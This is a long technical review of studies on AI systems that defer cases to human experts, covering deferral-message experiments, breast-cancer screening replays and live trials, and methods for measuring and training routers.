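Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured how telling people that the AI deferred affects their accuracy. The task was to say whether a photograph from a camera trap in the Serengeti showed an animal. A group of models scored each photograph from 0 to 1, and the router deferred those in a single range of scores where people were likely to be more accurate than the models. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs, or just under 1%. The AI was 97.8% accurate on the photographs it kept and 57.7% accurate on those it deferred.

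The researchers recruited 198 online participants and gave them a short training session with 10 practice examples. Each participant then judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 in each of four conditions. The following table shows their accuracy, with the figures in the last column calculated from the published averages:

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral message | 58.4% | about 56% |
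| Deferral message | 61.9% | about 59% |

When the AI's prediction was hidden, telling participants that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by a statistically significant 3.5 percentage points, or about 0.7 more correct answers out of 20 photographs. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti images took the same survey and also did better when told of the deferral, but two people are too few to establish an effect among experts.

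Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants inferred that the deferred photographs were difficult and concentrated harder on them, but this is a conjecture because they did not record how long participants took. The difference could also arise because participants took less care over the unlabelled photographs. Nobody told them that the AI had deferred all 80, so they may have assumed that it was confident about the ones without a message. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people checking facts online put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. If participants also put in less effort on the unlabelled photographs, the benefit would be smaller in a live queue, where experts know that every case is deferred.

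Another possibility is that participants changed their threshold for reporting an animal. About 70% of camera-trap photographs are empty, but half of the photographs in the survey contained an animal. If participants were too reluctant to report animals at first, a message that made them more willing to do so would have raised accuracy without improving their ability to spot them. Overall accuracy is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

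### The gap between 58% and 96%

Participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong, when they saw no prediction. The second figure is no better than guessing. (Seeing only the AI's wrong prediction lowered it to 41.9%.)

By contrast, individual volunteers had been 96.1% accurate on the photographs that the researchers used to tune the router. The 38-point gap between that figure and the 58.4% in the experiment is only a rough estimate of how much harder the deferred photographs were. The researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half, compared with 57.7% of all those it deferred. Judging by the 66.3% and 50.5% figures, restoring the original balance would raise participants' accuracy by only about one point, so the selection explains little of the gap.

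Differences in the people and their working conditions may account for more. The volunteers chose to label wildlife photographs for a public project, whereas the participants were paid to complete a 20-to-30-minute survey. Volunteers labelled some photographs in groups of three taken in quick succession, which could reveal a moving animal that a single photograph does not. The reference answer was also a consensus of volunteers' labels, so each volunteer helped set the answers used to judge their own accuracy.

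The deferred photographs were probably still much harder than average. The volunteers' existing labels for those 1,297 photographs would give a better estimate of the case-mix effect, because the same kind of people made them under the same conditions.

### Withheld predictions and missed treatments

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested a deferral message on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which is usually caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some patients have several of these conditions and others have none, and each condition has its own standard treatment. The clinicians rated how likely each condition was and chose treatments.

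The study used 45 cases based on real patients and a model that made a separate prediction for each condition, 135 in total. The researchers chose 28 predictions to withhold from some clinicians, about nine in ten of which were wrong. Each clinician assessed three cases without AI and then six with it, and three of those six involved at least one of the 28 predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the 28. Before continuing, the second group had to confirm that when the model deferred, it could have predicted either that the patient had the condition or that the patient did not.

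Clinicians made every decision themselves, so deferral here meant hiding advice rather than sending them a case that the model would otherwise have decided. The results for the 28 affected decisions were as follows:

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, as a share of those needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
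| Unnecessary treatments, as a share of those not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the error rates do not combine exactly to give the accuracies. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about their original level, but missed treatments remained significantly more common than without AI. The 7-point difference in treatment accuracy between no AI and withheld predictions was not statistically significant, so reporting only accuracy could have hidden the rise in missed treatments.

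Clinicians seem to have raised their threshold for diagnosing a condition when the model deferred on it. Calculated from the table, sensitivity (d') was about 0.9 both without AI and with predictions withheld, while the decision threshold (c) rose from 0.15 to 0.35. This interpretation is tentative, because neither diagnostic error rate differed significantly from its level without AI. For treatment, c rose less (by 0.13) and d' fell from 0.75 to 0.43, so a threshold shift cannot explain the whole change.

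Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have interpreted a deferral as the absence of a diagnosis, even though they had passed the knowledge check. They also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure may give less thought to pneumonia if the model has deferred on it. Some of this could be reasonable, since likely heart failure is already one explanation for the patient's breathlessness.

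The rise in missed treatments is harder to interpret because the three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could have affected the later answers. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, as an order effect would produce. However, wrong predictions can also cause missed treatments by rating a real condition as unlikely, so the two groups may have reached similar rates for different reasons. Where the model's predictions were mostly right, missed treatments did not rise in the later cases, but the clinicians could see those predictions. A group that assessed all nine cases without AI would have helped to show whether the order mattered.

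### Prior experience and perceived difficulty

Jabbour and colleagues also divided the clinicians by whether they had used a clinical decision support tool in their practice:

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy, 78 clinicians with experience | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Treatment accuracy, 181 without | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, with experience | 35% | 38% | 37% |
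| Missed treatments, without | 30% | 43% | 43% |

Clinicians with experience returned to their original accuracy when the predictions were withheld. Their rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for clinicians without experience. Experienced users may better understand that a deferral is not a negative finding. But the researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance, and the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians.

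The larger share of physicians is unlikely to explain the better recovery. Withholding the predictions rather than showing them raised accuracy by only 2 points among physicians, but by 13 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In both groups, the rate of missed treatments was 10 or 11 points higher than without AI.

Clinicians also rated the difficulty of each case from 1 (not at all difficult) to 4 (very difficult). The average was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with the mostly wrong predictions and 1.27 with predictions withheld. The message may have made cases seem slightly harder. But the ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale, even though clinicians got around four in ten of the affected treatment decisions wrong. Any extra difficulty they perceived did not make their treatment decisions more accurate.

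### Why the two studies may disagree

The deferral message appeared to help in the wildlife study and to cause missed treatments in the medical one. The designs differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Bondi and colleagues | Jabbour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 198 lay people | 259 clinicians |
| Answers required per case | One | Three |
| AI input on a case with a deferral | None, or the deferred prediction | Predictions for the other conditions |
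| Basis for deferral | The AI's score | Mainly whether the prediction was wrong |
| Comparison | Deferred photographs with no message | Cases without any AI |

The comparison in the last row matters most because it means the results may not conflict. People could do better when told that the AI deferred than when its prediction is missing without explanation, and still do worse than they would without AI. Bondi and colleagues did not test people working without AI, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test withholding predictions without a message. An experiment with all three conditions could separate the effect of the message from the effect of working with an AI system.

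The number of answers per case may also affect how experts respond to a deferral. When a case needs only one answer and the prediction is hidden, the expert sees no AI output besides the deferral. In the medical study, a deferral could appear beside high scores for other conditions, which may have made the deferred condition seem less likely. Jabbour and colleagues consider this a reason not to apply results from single-answer tasks to their setting, but neither study tested the effect by changing only the number of answers.

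How Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to withhold limits how far the medical results apply to a real router. They compared the model's predictions with the known diagnoses, which let them study the clinicians' response separately from the router's quality. A real router would not have the diagnosis, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show some wrong ones. The decisions it deferred might also be easier, since clinicians without AI were 76% accurate on decisions where the model was mostly right, compared with 62% on the 28 affected decisions.

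Expertise is the least certain explanation. The clinicians knew far more about their task than the online participants did, but the two wildlife experts also benefited from the message. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other datasets, uses of AI or levels of expertise. Their finding that it was better to hide the AI's prediction did not hold in the fact-checking study, where the best policy gave uncertain cases to people and showed them the prediction.

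### Newer experiments and learning over time

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment by late 2026. The closest newer work, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), is a study of how withholding advice affects people's use of later advice. Its 455 online participants made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. The AI showed one group "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions and always gave the other group advice. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

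Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills most highly, acceptance of the final advice was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it had not. Among the rest, acceptance was 68.1% and 73.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Confident participants who always received advice became less willing to accept it as the session went on, and withholding some advice seems to have prevented this decline. Confident participants also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice.

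A deferral can therefore affect how people respond to the AI on other cases. This matters more in systems like the one in the medical study, where clinicians still see some predictions, than in systems where the model decides the other cases alone and the expert never sees its output. The experiment also provides little evidence about accuracy on the deferred cases, because the AI withheld advice at random. The message therefore carried no real information about difficulty, although participants had read that the AI would advise when it judged its input beneficial.

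Some new methods still assume that withholding a prediction does not itself affect people's decisions. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) developed a system that learns when to show people an AI's advice. To estimate how people would do on a given case without the advice, they used answers from people who had worked without AI assistance. They also assumed that a person's decision depends only on the information disclosed for that case, which rules out people inferring anything from the fact that the system withheld advice.

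In one of two user studies, which had 545 participants in total, people classifying emails as legitimate or fraudulent followed the AI's advice 96% of the time when they had requested it and 85% of the time when the system showed it unprompted. In an image task, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Neither study tested a deferral message, but the email result suggests that the way advice is delivered can affect whether people follow it.

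The wording of the message may matter too. Wolczynski and colleagues tested their instructions on 360 people before the experiment. They warn that users may see an AI's unexplained silence as failure or incompetence. Pesenti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, telling people that one class may be more common among deferred cases. This might have helped the galaxy participants who seemed to expect an even mix. Neither the wildlife study nor the medical one compared different wordings.

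Experts who work with a router for months could learn how often deferred cases turn out to be positive, or which kinds of case are difficult for the model. They might also start to ignore a message that appears on every case. Neither Bondi and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues followed participants beyond one short survey, so their results describe only a first reaction.

The clinicians had especially little chance to learn, since those in the deferral group saw only about four deferral messages each. To tell reliably whether 30% or 50% of deferred cases are positive, an expert would need to find out the correct answer for about 50 of them, which could take a long time in a field such as cancer screening.

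## Measuring expert accuracy when routing is live

Replay evaluation takes few resources and puts no patient at risk. But to measure a behaviour effect, researchers need decisions that experts made while the router was running, and a fair baseline to compare them with.

### Replay evaluation step by step

A replay needs past cases for which researchers know the expert's decision, the true answer and the model's score. They then:

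1. choose the router's thresholds on one part of the data;
2. apply the router to the rest, to see which cases it would keep and which it would defer;
3. take the model's decision on each kept case and the expert's old decision on each deferred case;
4. compare all these decisions with the true answers.

In the earlier notation, where a0 and a1 are the expert's accuracy without and with routing, b is the model's accuracy and f is the deferral rate, the replay estimates the team's accuracy as

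(1 − f) × E[b | kept] + f × E[a0 | deferred].

The live team's accuracy depends on a1 instead of a0. Replay captures the case-mix effect because it averages the accuracy of the expert's old decisions over the deferred cases only. It leaves out the behaviour effect, so the live result will differ from the replay by f × E[a1 − a0 | deferred]. In the earlier worked example, the difference is 0.2 × −9.6, or −1.9 percentage points.

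A low deferral rate keeps this error small for overall accuracy, but the error can still be large for sensitivity because it depends on the share of positive cases the router defers. If a router defers 30% of scans but 90% of cancers, a 10-point fall in the radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers lowers the system's sensitivity by 9 points.

### Two replays of breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a router retrospectively on German screening data. Their full dataset held about 1.2 million exams from eight sites. The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites whose data were not used to train the AI, weighted to restore the normal share of cancers. The router classed exams with low AI scores as normal and those with very high scores as suspicious. For exams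 in between, the researchers used radiologists' decisions from routine work, before any consensus meeting. Two radiologists had read each exam independently, so the researchers averaged their decisions.

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; journal version 2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested a system called CoDoC. For each AI score, CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right, and it defers to the clinician when the clinician is. The British test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. For the clinician's decision, the researchers reused either the first reader's decision or the final decision after two readings and any arbitration.

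| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: one radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Germany: AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Germany: AI with referral to one radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| UK: first reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| UK: double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| UK: AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| UK: CoDoC with deferral to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| UK: CoDoC with deferral to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

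CoDoC could run at several settings, and the table shows the ones that favoured specificity. When deferred cases went to double reading, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. In the German replay, the AI correctly cleared 63.0% of normal exams.

These results are for the whole team. Leibig and colleagues report that the AI was very accurate on the exams it decided, with an area under the curve of 0.982, but their main results do not give the radiologists' accuracy on the exams it referred. The main results for CoDoC also omit this figure.

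The German figures do allow a rough estimate of radiologists' specificity on the exams routed to them. The researchers set the upper threshold so that the AI would wrongly flag 2% of normal exams. If that rate held at the two test sites, where the AI cleared 63% of normal exams, the remaining 35% went to radiologists. For the team to reach its specificity of 94.3%, radiologists must have cleared 31.3 of those 35 percentage points. That is a specificity of about 89%, compared with 93.4% on all exams.

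Leibig and colleagues also tried several lower thresholds, which allow a similar calculation for some of the cancers. When they moved from a threshold that kept 99% of cancers out of the "normal" group to one that kept out 95%, the team's sensitivity fell from 91.0% to 88.3%. About 4% of cancers no longer went to the radiologists, and sensitivity fell by 2.7 points, so the radiologists had been finding roughly two-thirds of those cancers. The cancers that the AI scored as least suspicious were therefore harder than average for radiologists too. Both estimates describe the case-mix effect, because the radiologists didn't know about the router.

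A modest change in readers' behaviour could cancel the gains in either study. In the UK replay, deferring about a third of exams to double reading raised specificity by 0.8 points over double reading alone. If routing lowered the readers' specificity on those exams by 2.4 points, the gain would disappear. Specificity fell by far more than that in the rereading study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, although prevalence was not the only difference in that study.

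Both teams recognised the limitation. Leibig and colleagues treated the AI's confident decisions as final to avoid modelling how radiologists respond to the AI. Dvijotham and colleagues write that measuring the effect of clinician-AI interaction would require prospective studies.

Replay can still rule out unpromising routers. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that screen chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. CoDoC improved on three of them. For the other two, even a deferral rule tuned on the test cases barely beat the AI alone. A live trial of routing with those two would make sense only if there were reason to think routing would make radiologists more accurate.

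Simulations without recorded decisions can also leave out the case-mix effect. In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, the security-alert model with a fixed 90% detection rate, attacks are 2% of events but about 12% of alerts, by the model's figures. The model keeps the analysts' detection and false-positive rates constant despite that sixfold increase and regardless of how hard the alerts are. The paper lists constant analyst accuracy among its limitations and suggests modelling fatigue in future work.

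### Randomising queues and rereading cases

To measure the behaviour effect, researchers need the expert's accuracy on the same kinds of case with and without routing. They can randomly assign reading sessions to be routed or unrouted. The router scores every case in both, but in unrouted sessions the expert reads every case without seeing the scores. Researchers then compare the expert's accuracy on cases the router deferred in routed sessions with accuracy on cases it would have deferred in unrouted ones.

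In the worked example, this comparison would be between 68% and 77.6%, which isolates the behaviour effect. Without the silent router, researchers would see only the total fall from 93.9% to 68%.

Researchers must randomise whole queues. If they randomised individual cases within a session, the expert would work through one mixed queue whose length and share of positives matched neither routed nor unrouted work. In their experiments on deferral messages, Bondi and colleagues and Jabbour and colleagues each varied what people saw on individual cases, so they could measure how people responded to the message but not to a changed queue.

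Such trials must be large when positives are rare. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 290 positives per group, at 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. If 6 in 1,000 women have a detectable cancer and the router defers all of these cases to radiologists, each group needs about 48,000 women. The number rises because decisions by the same radiologist tend to be correlated.

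Rereading needs fewer cases because each one serves as its own control. The same experts judge the same cases in a routed queue and among ordinary cases, several weeks apart and in random order. Suppose experts find 15% of the positives only in the unrouted queue and 5% only in the routed one, again a 10-point fall. About 155 positives, each read twice, would be enough to detect it. But experts may remember cases, and a realistic unrouted queue requires them to read many easy ones too. They may also work differently when they know that no patient depends on the answer.

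An experiment can compare participants both with themselves and with each other. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) describes a planned second round of its fact-checking study, in which 2,000 participants would each assess eight claims under each of several ways of showing AI information. Comparing a participant with themselves removes differences in skill, while comparing different participants avoids carry-over from one way of showing the information to the next.

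In the later paper from this project, Agarwal and colleagues found that their method accurately predicted the performance of collaboration policies they had not used to build it, even though people reduced their effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. This suggests that a forecast can work if researchers first measure how people respond. It is unknown whether the same holds for specialists who work with a router for months.

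### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Cases just above and just below a router's threshold are nearly alike, but those on one side go to the expert and those on the other stay with the model. Palomba and colleagues use this similarity in their causal framework for deferral. Each case has two potential outcomes: whether the expert would be right if the router deferred it, and whether the model would be right if the router did not. The effect of deferring the case is 1 if only the expert would be right, −1 if only the model would be, and 0 otherwise.

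Which effects researchers can estimate depends on whether they can see the model's answers on deferred cases:

| Estimate | Meaning | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on one deferred case | Whether deferral corrected an error, caused one or made no difference | Expert's and model's on that case |
| Average effect on deferred cases | Expert's accuracy minus the model's on the queue | Expert's and model's on every deferred case |
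| Average effect within a group | The same difference for, say, female patients | Expert's and model's on that group's deferred cases |
| Effect at the threshold | Expert's accuracy minus the model's on borderline cases | Expert's on deferred cases, model's on the others |

Group estimates can reveal problems that an average hides. On chest X-rays, deferring 20% of cases raised accuracy on the deferred images of male patients by 26 percentage points. The gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant.

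Researchers estimate the effect at the threshold with a regression discontinuity design. They fit one curve to the expert's results just above the threshold and another to the model's results just below it, then measure the gap between the curves at the threshold. The router should defer more cases if the gap is positive and fewer if it is negative. In simulated data, the gap was −36 points when the model decided 20% of cases and +49 points when it decided 60%. It was close to zero between 40% and 50%, where the team was most accurate. On real datasets, most estimates were not significant, partly because few cases lie near the threshold.

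The design assumes that expert and model accuracy would both change smoothly across the threshold. Palomba and colleagues point out that this assumption could fail if experts put extra effort into deferred cases. With live data, the gap would still correctly compare the model with the expert working under that router, because all the expert's decisions come from deferred cases. It would not show how the expert would do with no router or with a different threshold. None of the estimates in the table compares a routed expert with an unrouted one, so none measures the behaviour effect.

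A threshold can reveal a change in how experts judge cases if they see cases on both sides of it. Suppose radiologists read every scan but see a "normal" tag on those the AI scores below 30. If their recall rate drops suddenly between scores of 31 and 29, the tag is the likely cause, since the scans barely differ. This comparison misses anything that affects both sides equally, such as a shorter queue.

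Changing the threshold can reveal those wider effects. If a hospital lowers its deferral rate from 40% to 20%, the expert still gets the hardest 20% of cases. A change in the expert's accuracy on those cases would be a behaviour effect if patients, staff and equipment stayed the same.

### Live screening studies

Three large studies have tested AI in working breast screening programmes. They differ in what the AI routed and in what radiologists saw:

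| | PRAIM, Germany | GEMINI, UK | MASAI, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 461,818 | 10,889 | 105,915 |
| Comparison | Radiologists chose when to use the AI | Routine double reading of the same women | Random assignment to AI support or double reading |
| What the AI routed | Nothing away from radiologists | 1,345 exams to an extra review | Exams to one or two radiologists |
| What readers saw | "Normal" tags and alerts | No AI output, except in the extra review | Marks on suspicious findings |

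In PRAIM, the German study whose reading times appeared earlier, two radiologists still read every exam, so the exams the AI did not tag as normal only resemble a deferred set. Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. Recalls were slightly lower with AI support (37.4 versus 38.3 per 1,000). These figures are adjusted for which radiologists read the exam and whether the AI had tagged it as normal.

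The adjustment was necessary because the tags influenced which software the radiologists used. Some opened the tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, recalls were more common with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4).

In PRAIM's published counts, the detection rate among exams without a "normal" tag was 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group. This is the closest PRAIM comes to measuring readers on routed cases, but the counts are unadjusted and include cancers that radiologists reported only after an alert. In more than half of the AI group's exams, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer.

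Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group. This calculation reuses decisions on untagged exams from radiologists who were also reading tagged ones.

GEMINI also mixed live and simulated routing (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The routine readers did not see the AI's output. If the AI would have recalled a woman and the routine readers had not, two or three senior readers reviewed her exam with the suspicious areas marked. They recalled 55 of the 1,345 women whose exams they reviewed, and 11 of the 55 had cancer. Almost two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less.

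The senior readers knew that the AI had flagged each exam, and four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration. The live result therefore reflects the combined effects of an extra reading, experienced readers, the AI's marks and an unusual set of exams, and there was no comparison group to separate these effects.

The study's main workflow also let the AI replace the second reader whenever the AI and the first reader agreed that no recall was needed. This workflow would have found 10.4% more cancers than routine reading with up to 31% less work, but the replacement was simulated. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation assumes readers perform the same when their workload changes. They also suggest that awareness of the study may have improved routine reading, which would make comparisons with the centre's earlier results unreliable.

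MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial described in the background, assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI support and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in the AI-supported group, one radiologist read exams with AI scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

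*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so AI support met the trial's standard for being no worse. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* adds that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that AI support reduced reading by 44.2%.

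MASAI gives the strongest evidence of the three that a programme can route exams and perform at least as well as before, because it used random assignment. Its overall sensitivity does not show how accurate the radiologists were on routed exams, since the AI changed the number of readers, marked the images and altered the mix of exams that second readers saw. Radiologists could have become worse at judging unmarked images while the marks more than offset that decline.

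Exams with a score of 10 would allow a closer comparison, because each had two readers in both the AI group and the control group. Researchers could run the same AI on the control group's exams and compare detection among those with a score of 10 in each group. The marks and the queue would still differ between the groups.

### Finding the cases the expert missed

All these comparisons depend on knowing which decisions were wrong. In screening, only recalled women have further tests, which reveal false alarms within weeks, but a missed cancer may take years to appear. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and senior readers in GEMINI dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 flagged exams. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, and both research teams are waiting for follow-up data.

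Incomplete follow-up makes experts look better than they are and can hide part of a behaviour effect. Suppose a queue contains 100 cancers, radiologists find 70, and half of the missed cancers appear during two years of follow-up. Measured sensitivity is then 70 out of 85, or 82%. If routing reduced the number found to 60, measured sensitivity would be 60 out of 80, or 75%, so a true fall of 10 points would be measured as 7. Before any missed cancers appeared, measured sensitivity would be 100% in both cases and would show no fall.

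Much of the difference between the two replay studies comes from which cancers they counted. Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that screening had found, so a German radiologist's sensitivity of 87.2% is a share of the cancers two readers found together. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, German screening detected about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Multiplying 87.2% by that detection rate gives roughly 62%, close to the 62.7% sensitivity of British first readers in the CoDoC data, where researchers followed women for 39 months.

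A cancer found during longer follow-up may not have been visible on the original scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in retrospect, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer in the mammograms of 82 women (69%). Counting all interval cancers as reading errors would therefore exaggerate how often radiologists overlook a visible cancer.

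Random assignment helps because both groups should contain about the same number of cancers. The ratio of cancers found is then the ratio of the two sensitivities, even if nobody knows how many were missed. In the example of 100 cancers, 60 divided by 70 is 0.86, which gives the correct relative fall of 14%.

In MASAI, the ratio of cancers found was 1.29, while the ratio of the reported sensitivities, which depend on follow-up, was only 1.09. Calculated from the published rates, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the follow-up period, and others might never have caused illness. Chance may also have contributed to the difference.

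The best solution is to test everyone, whatever the expert decides. In the tuberculosis data that Dvijotham and colleagues used, all 23,954 people had both a chest X-ray and a laboratory test, so the researchers could identify missed cases immediately. Where the definitive test is invasive or expensive, a programme can instead test a random sample of the cases that experts cleared. If experts clear 900 deferred cases, and a check of 90 chosen at random finds two positives, the estimated total is 20 misses. An estimate based on two positives is very imprecise. If the check is only another reading of the same image, it will also miss any disease that the image does not show.

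## Training a router when the expert responds to it

A router needs estimates of the expert's accuracy on the cases it might defer. Records collected without routing often contain few such cases. Several existing methods can reduce this case-mix problem, but none of them helps if the router itself changes the expert's accuracy on deferred cases, because retraining the router may then change that accuracy again.

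### Collecting labels where deferral is likely

Suppose the organisation in the 1,000-case example asks its expert to judge 200 cases drawn at random. Only about 40 of them will be hard. The standard error of the expert's estimated accuracy on those 40 is 6.6 percentage points, which is larger than the expert's true advantage over the model on hard cases (5.6 points). If all 200 cases were hard, the standard error would be 2.9 points.

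Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, designed an algorithm that chooses which cases the expert should judge. It starts with a set of candidate rules, each of which predicts where the expert will be wrong. It then proceeds as follows:

1. find cases on which the remaining candidates make different predictions;
2. ask the expert to judge a batch of these cases;
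3. discard every candidate that the expert's answers contradict, and repeat;
4. use a surviving candidate to predict the expert's errors on all other cases, and train the model and router on the result.

When cases are chosen at random, the number of expert answers needed to come within ε of the lowest possible error rate grows slightly faster than 1/ε². Reducing ε from 10% to 1% therefore takes more than 100 times as many answers, compared with only about twice as many with this algorithm.

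The guarantee holds only if some combination of model and router makes no errors and one of the candidate rules predicts the expert's errors perfectly. Real experts sometimes judge the same case differently on different days, so one careless answer could eliminate the best rule. Charusaie and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with a single feature, where the expert was always right below a cut-off and always wrong above it.

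Collecting labels can also change the behaviour that the organisation wants to measure. An expert who does worse when a queue is full of hard cases will also do worse in a labelling session of 200 hard cases. The organisation should mix the hard cases into ordinary work if it wants to measure the expert's accuracy without routing, and present them as the router would if it wants to measure accuracy under routing.

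### Reweighting existing records

An organisation that already has unrouted records can reweight them to resemble the planned queue. Each record of a case x gets the weight

w(x) = P(deferred | x) / P(deferred).

If the router will defer all 200 hard cases and a random 200 of the 800 easy ones, each hard record gets a weight of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 and each easy record a weight of 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625. The expert's weighted average accuracy is then 87.8%, matching the earlier calculation for this queue. This estimate is correct if the expert's behaviour does not change. It is less precise than an ordinary average because the 1,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones.

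Reweighting fails when the records contain no cases of a kind that the router will defer. If a hospital has always sent one type of scan to another department, reweighting its records can't show how well its own radiologists would read that type. Reweighting is also unreliable when a kind of case is very rare in the records but common in the queue. If one type of scan makes up 0.5% of the records and half of the queue, each recorded scan of that type gets a weight of 100, and a few lucky or unlucky readings can dominate the estimate.

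### Learning an expert's accuracy from a few answers

Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, used plentiful true answers to make up for a shortage of expert answers. They first trained a network on the true answers so that it learned which features distinguish the cases. A small second model used those features to predict whether the expert would be right. It learned from the few cases the expert had judged and from its own most confident predictions on the rest. For each unjudged case, the researchers then generated an artificial expert answer, using the true answer if the second model expected the expert to be right and a random wrong answer otherwise. Most methods for learning to defer can train on the combined real and artificial expert answers.

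One test used simulated experts and photographs in 20 categories. A system trained with six expert answers per category, or 120 in total, was about 99% as accurate as one trained with expert answers for every case. Another test used chest X-rays and a real radiologist's judgements of whether each image showed airspace opacity, an abnormal density in the lungs. There were only two categories, so six answers for each came to 12, and the system was again about 99% as accurate as the fully trained one.

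A relative loss of 1% can still matter because the gain from deferral is often small. In the 1,000-case example without a behaviour effect, deferral raised correct decisions from 920 to 931, and a 1% loss would reduce that to 922. In the tests by Hemmer and colleagues, the combined systems still beat both the expert and the model working alone.

They selected the cases for the expert to judge at random, and a random sample of 12 will miss most rare kinds of case. They suggest that future work choose more representative cases. When expert answers are scarce, Charusaie and colleagues found it better to train the model on all the cases first and then the router on the judged ones, rather than train both together on the judged cases alone.

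### When accuracy depends on the router

If the training answers come from unrouted work, all these methods estimate a0(x), the expert's accuracy on case x without routing. Let a(x, r) be the expert's accuracy on the same case while router r is in use. It could depend on the queue's prevalence, length or share of hard cases.

In the 1,000-case example, suppose that the expert's accuracy depends only on the hard share s. It is 0.80 − 0.12s on hard cases and stays at 98% on easy ones. This matches the earlier hard-case figures of 77.6% in unrouted work (s = 0.2) and 68% in a queue of only hard cases (s = 1). The model is right on 72% of hard cases, so the expert is more accurate on them only when s is below two-thirds.

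As before, the expert has time for only 200 cases. A router trained on unrouted records sends only hard cases, so the system makes 912 correct decisions. After retraining on results from that queue, the router sends only easy cases instead, which raises the total to 922.

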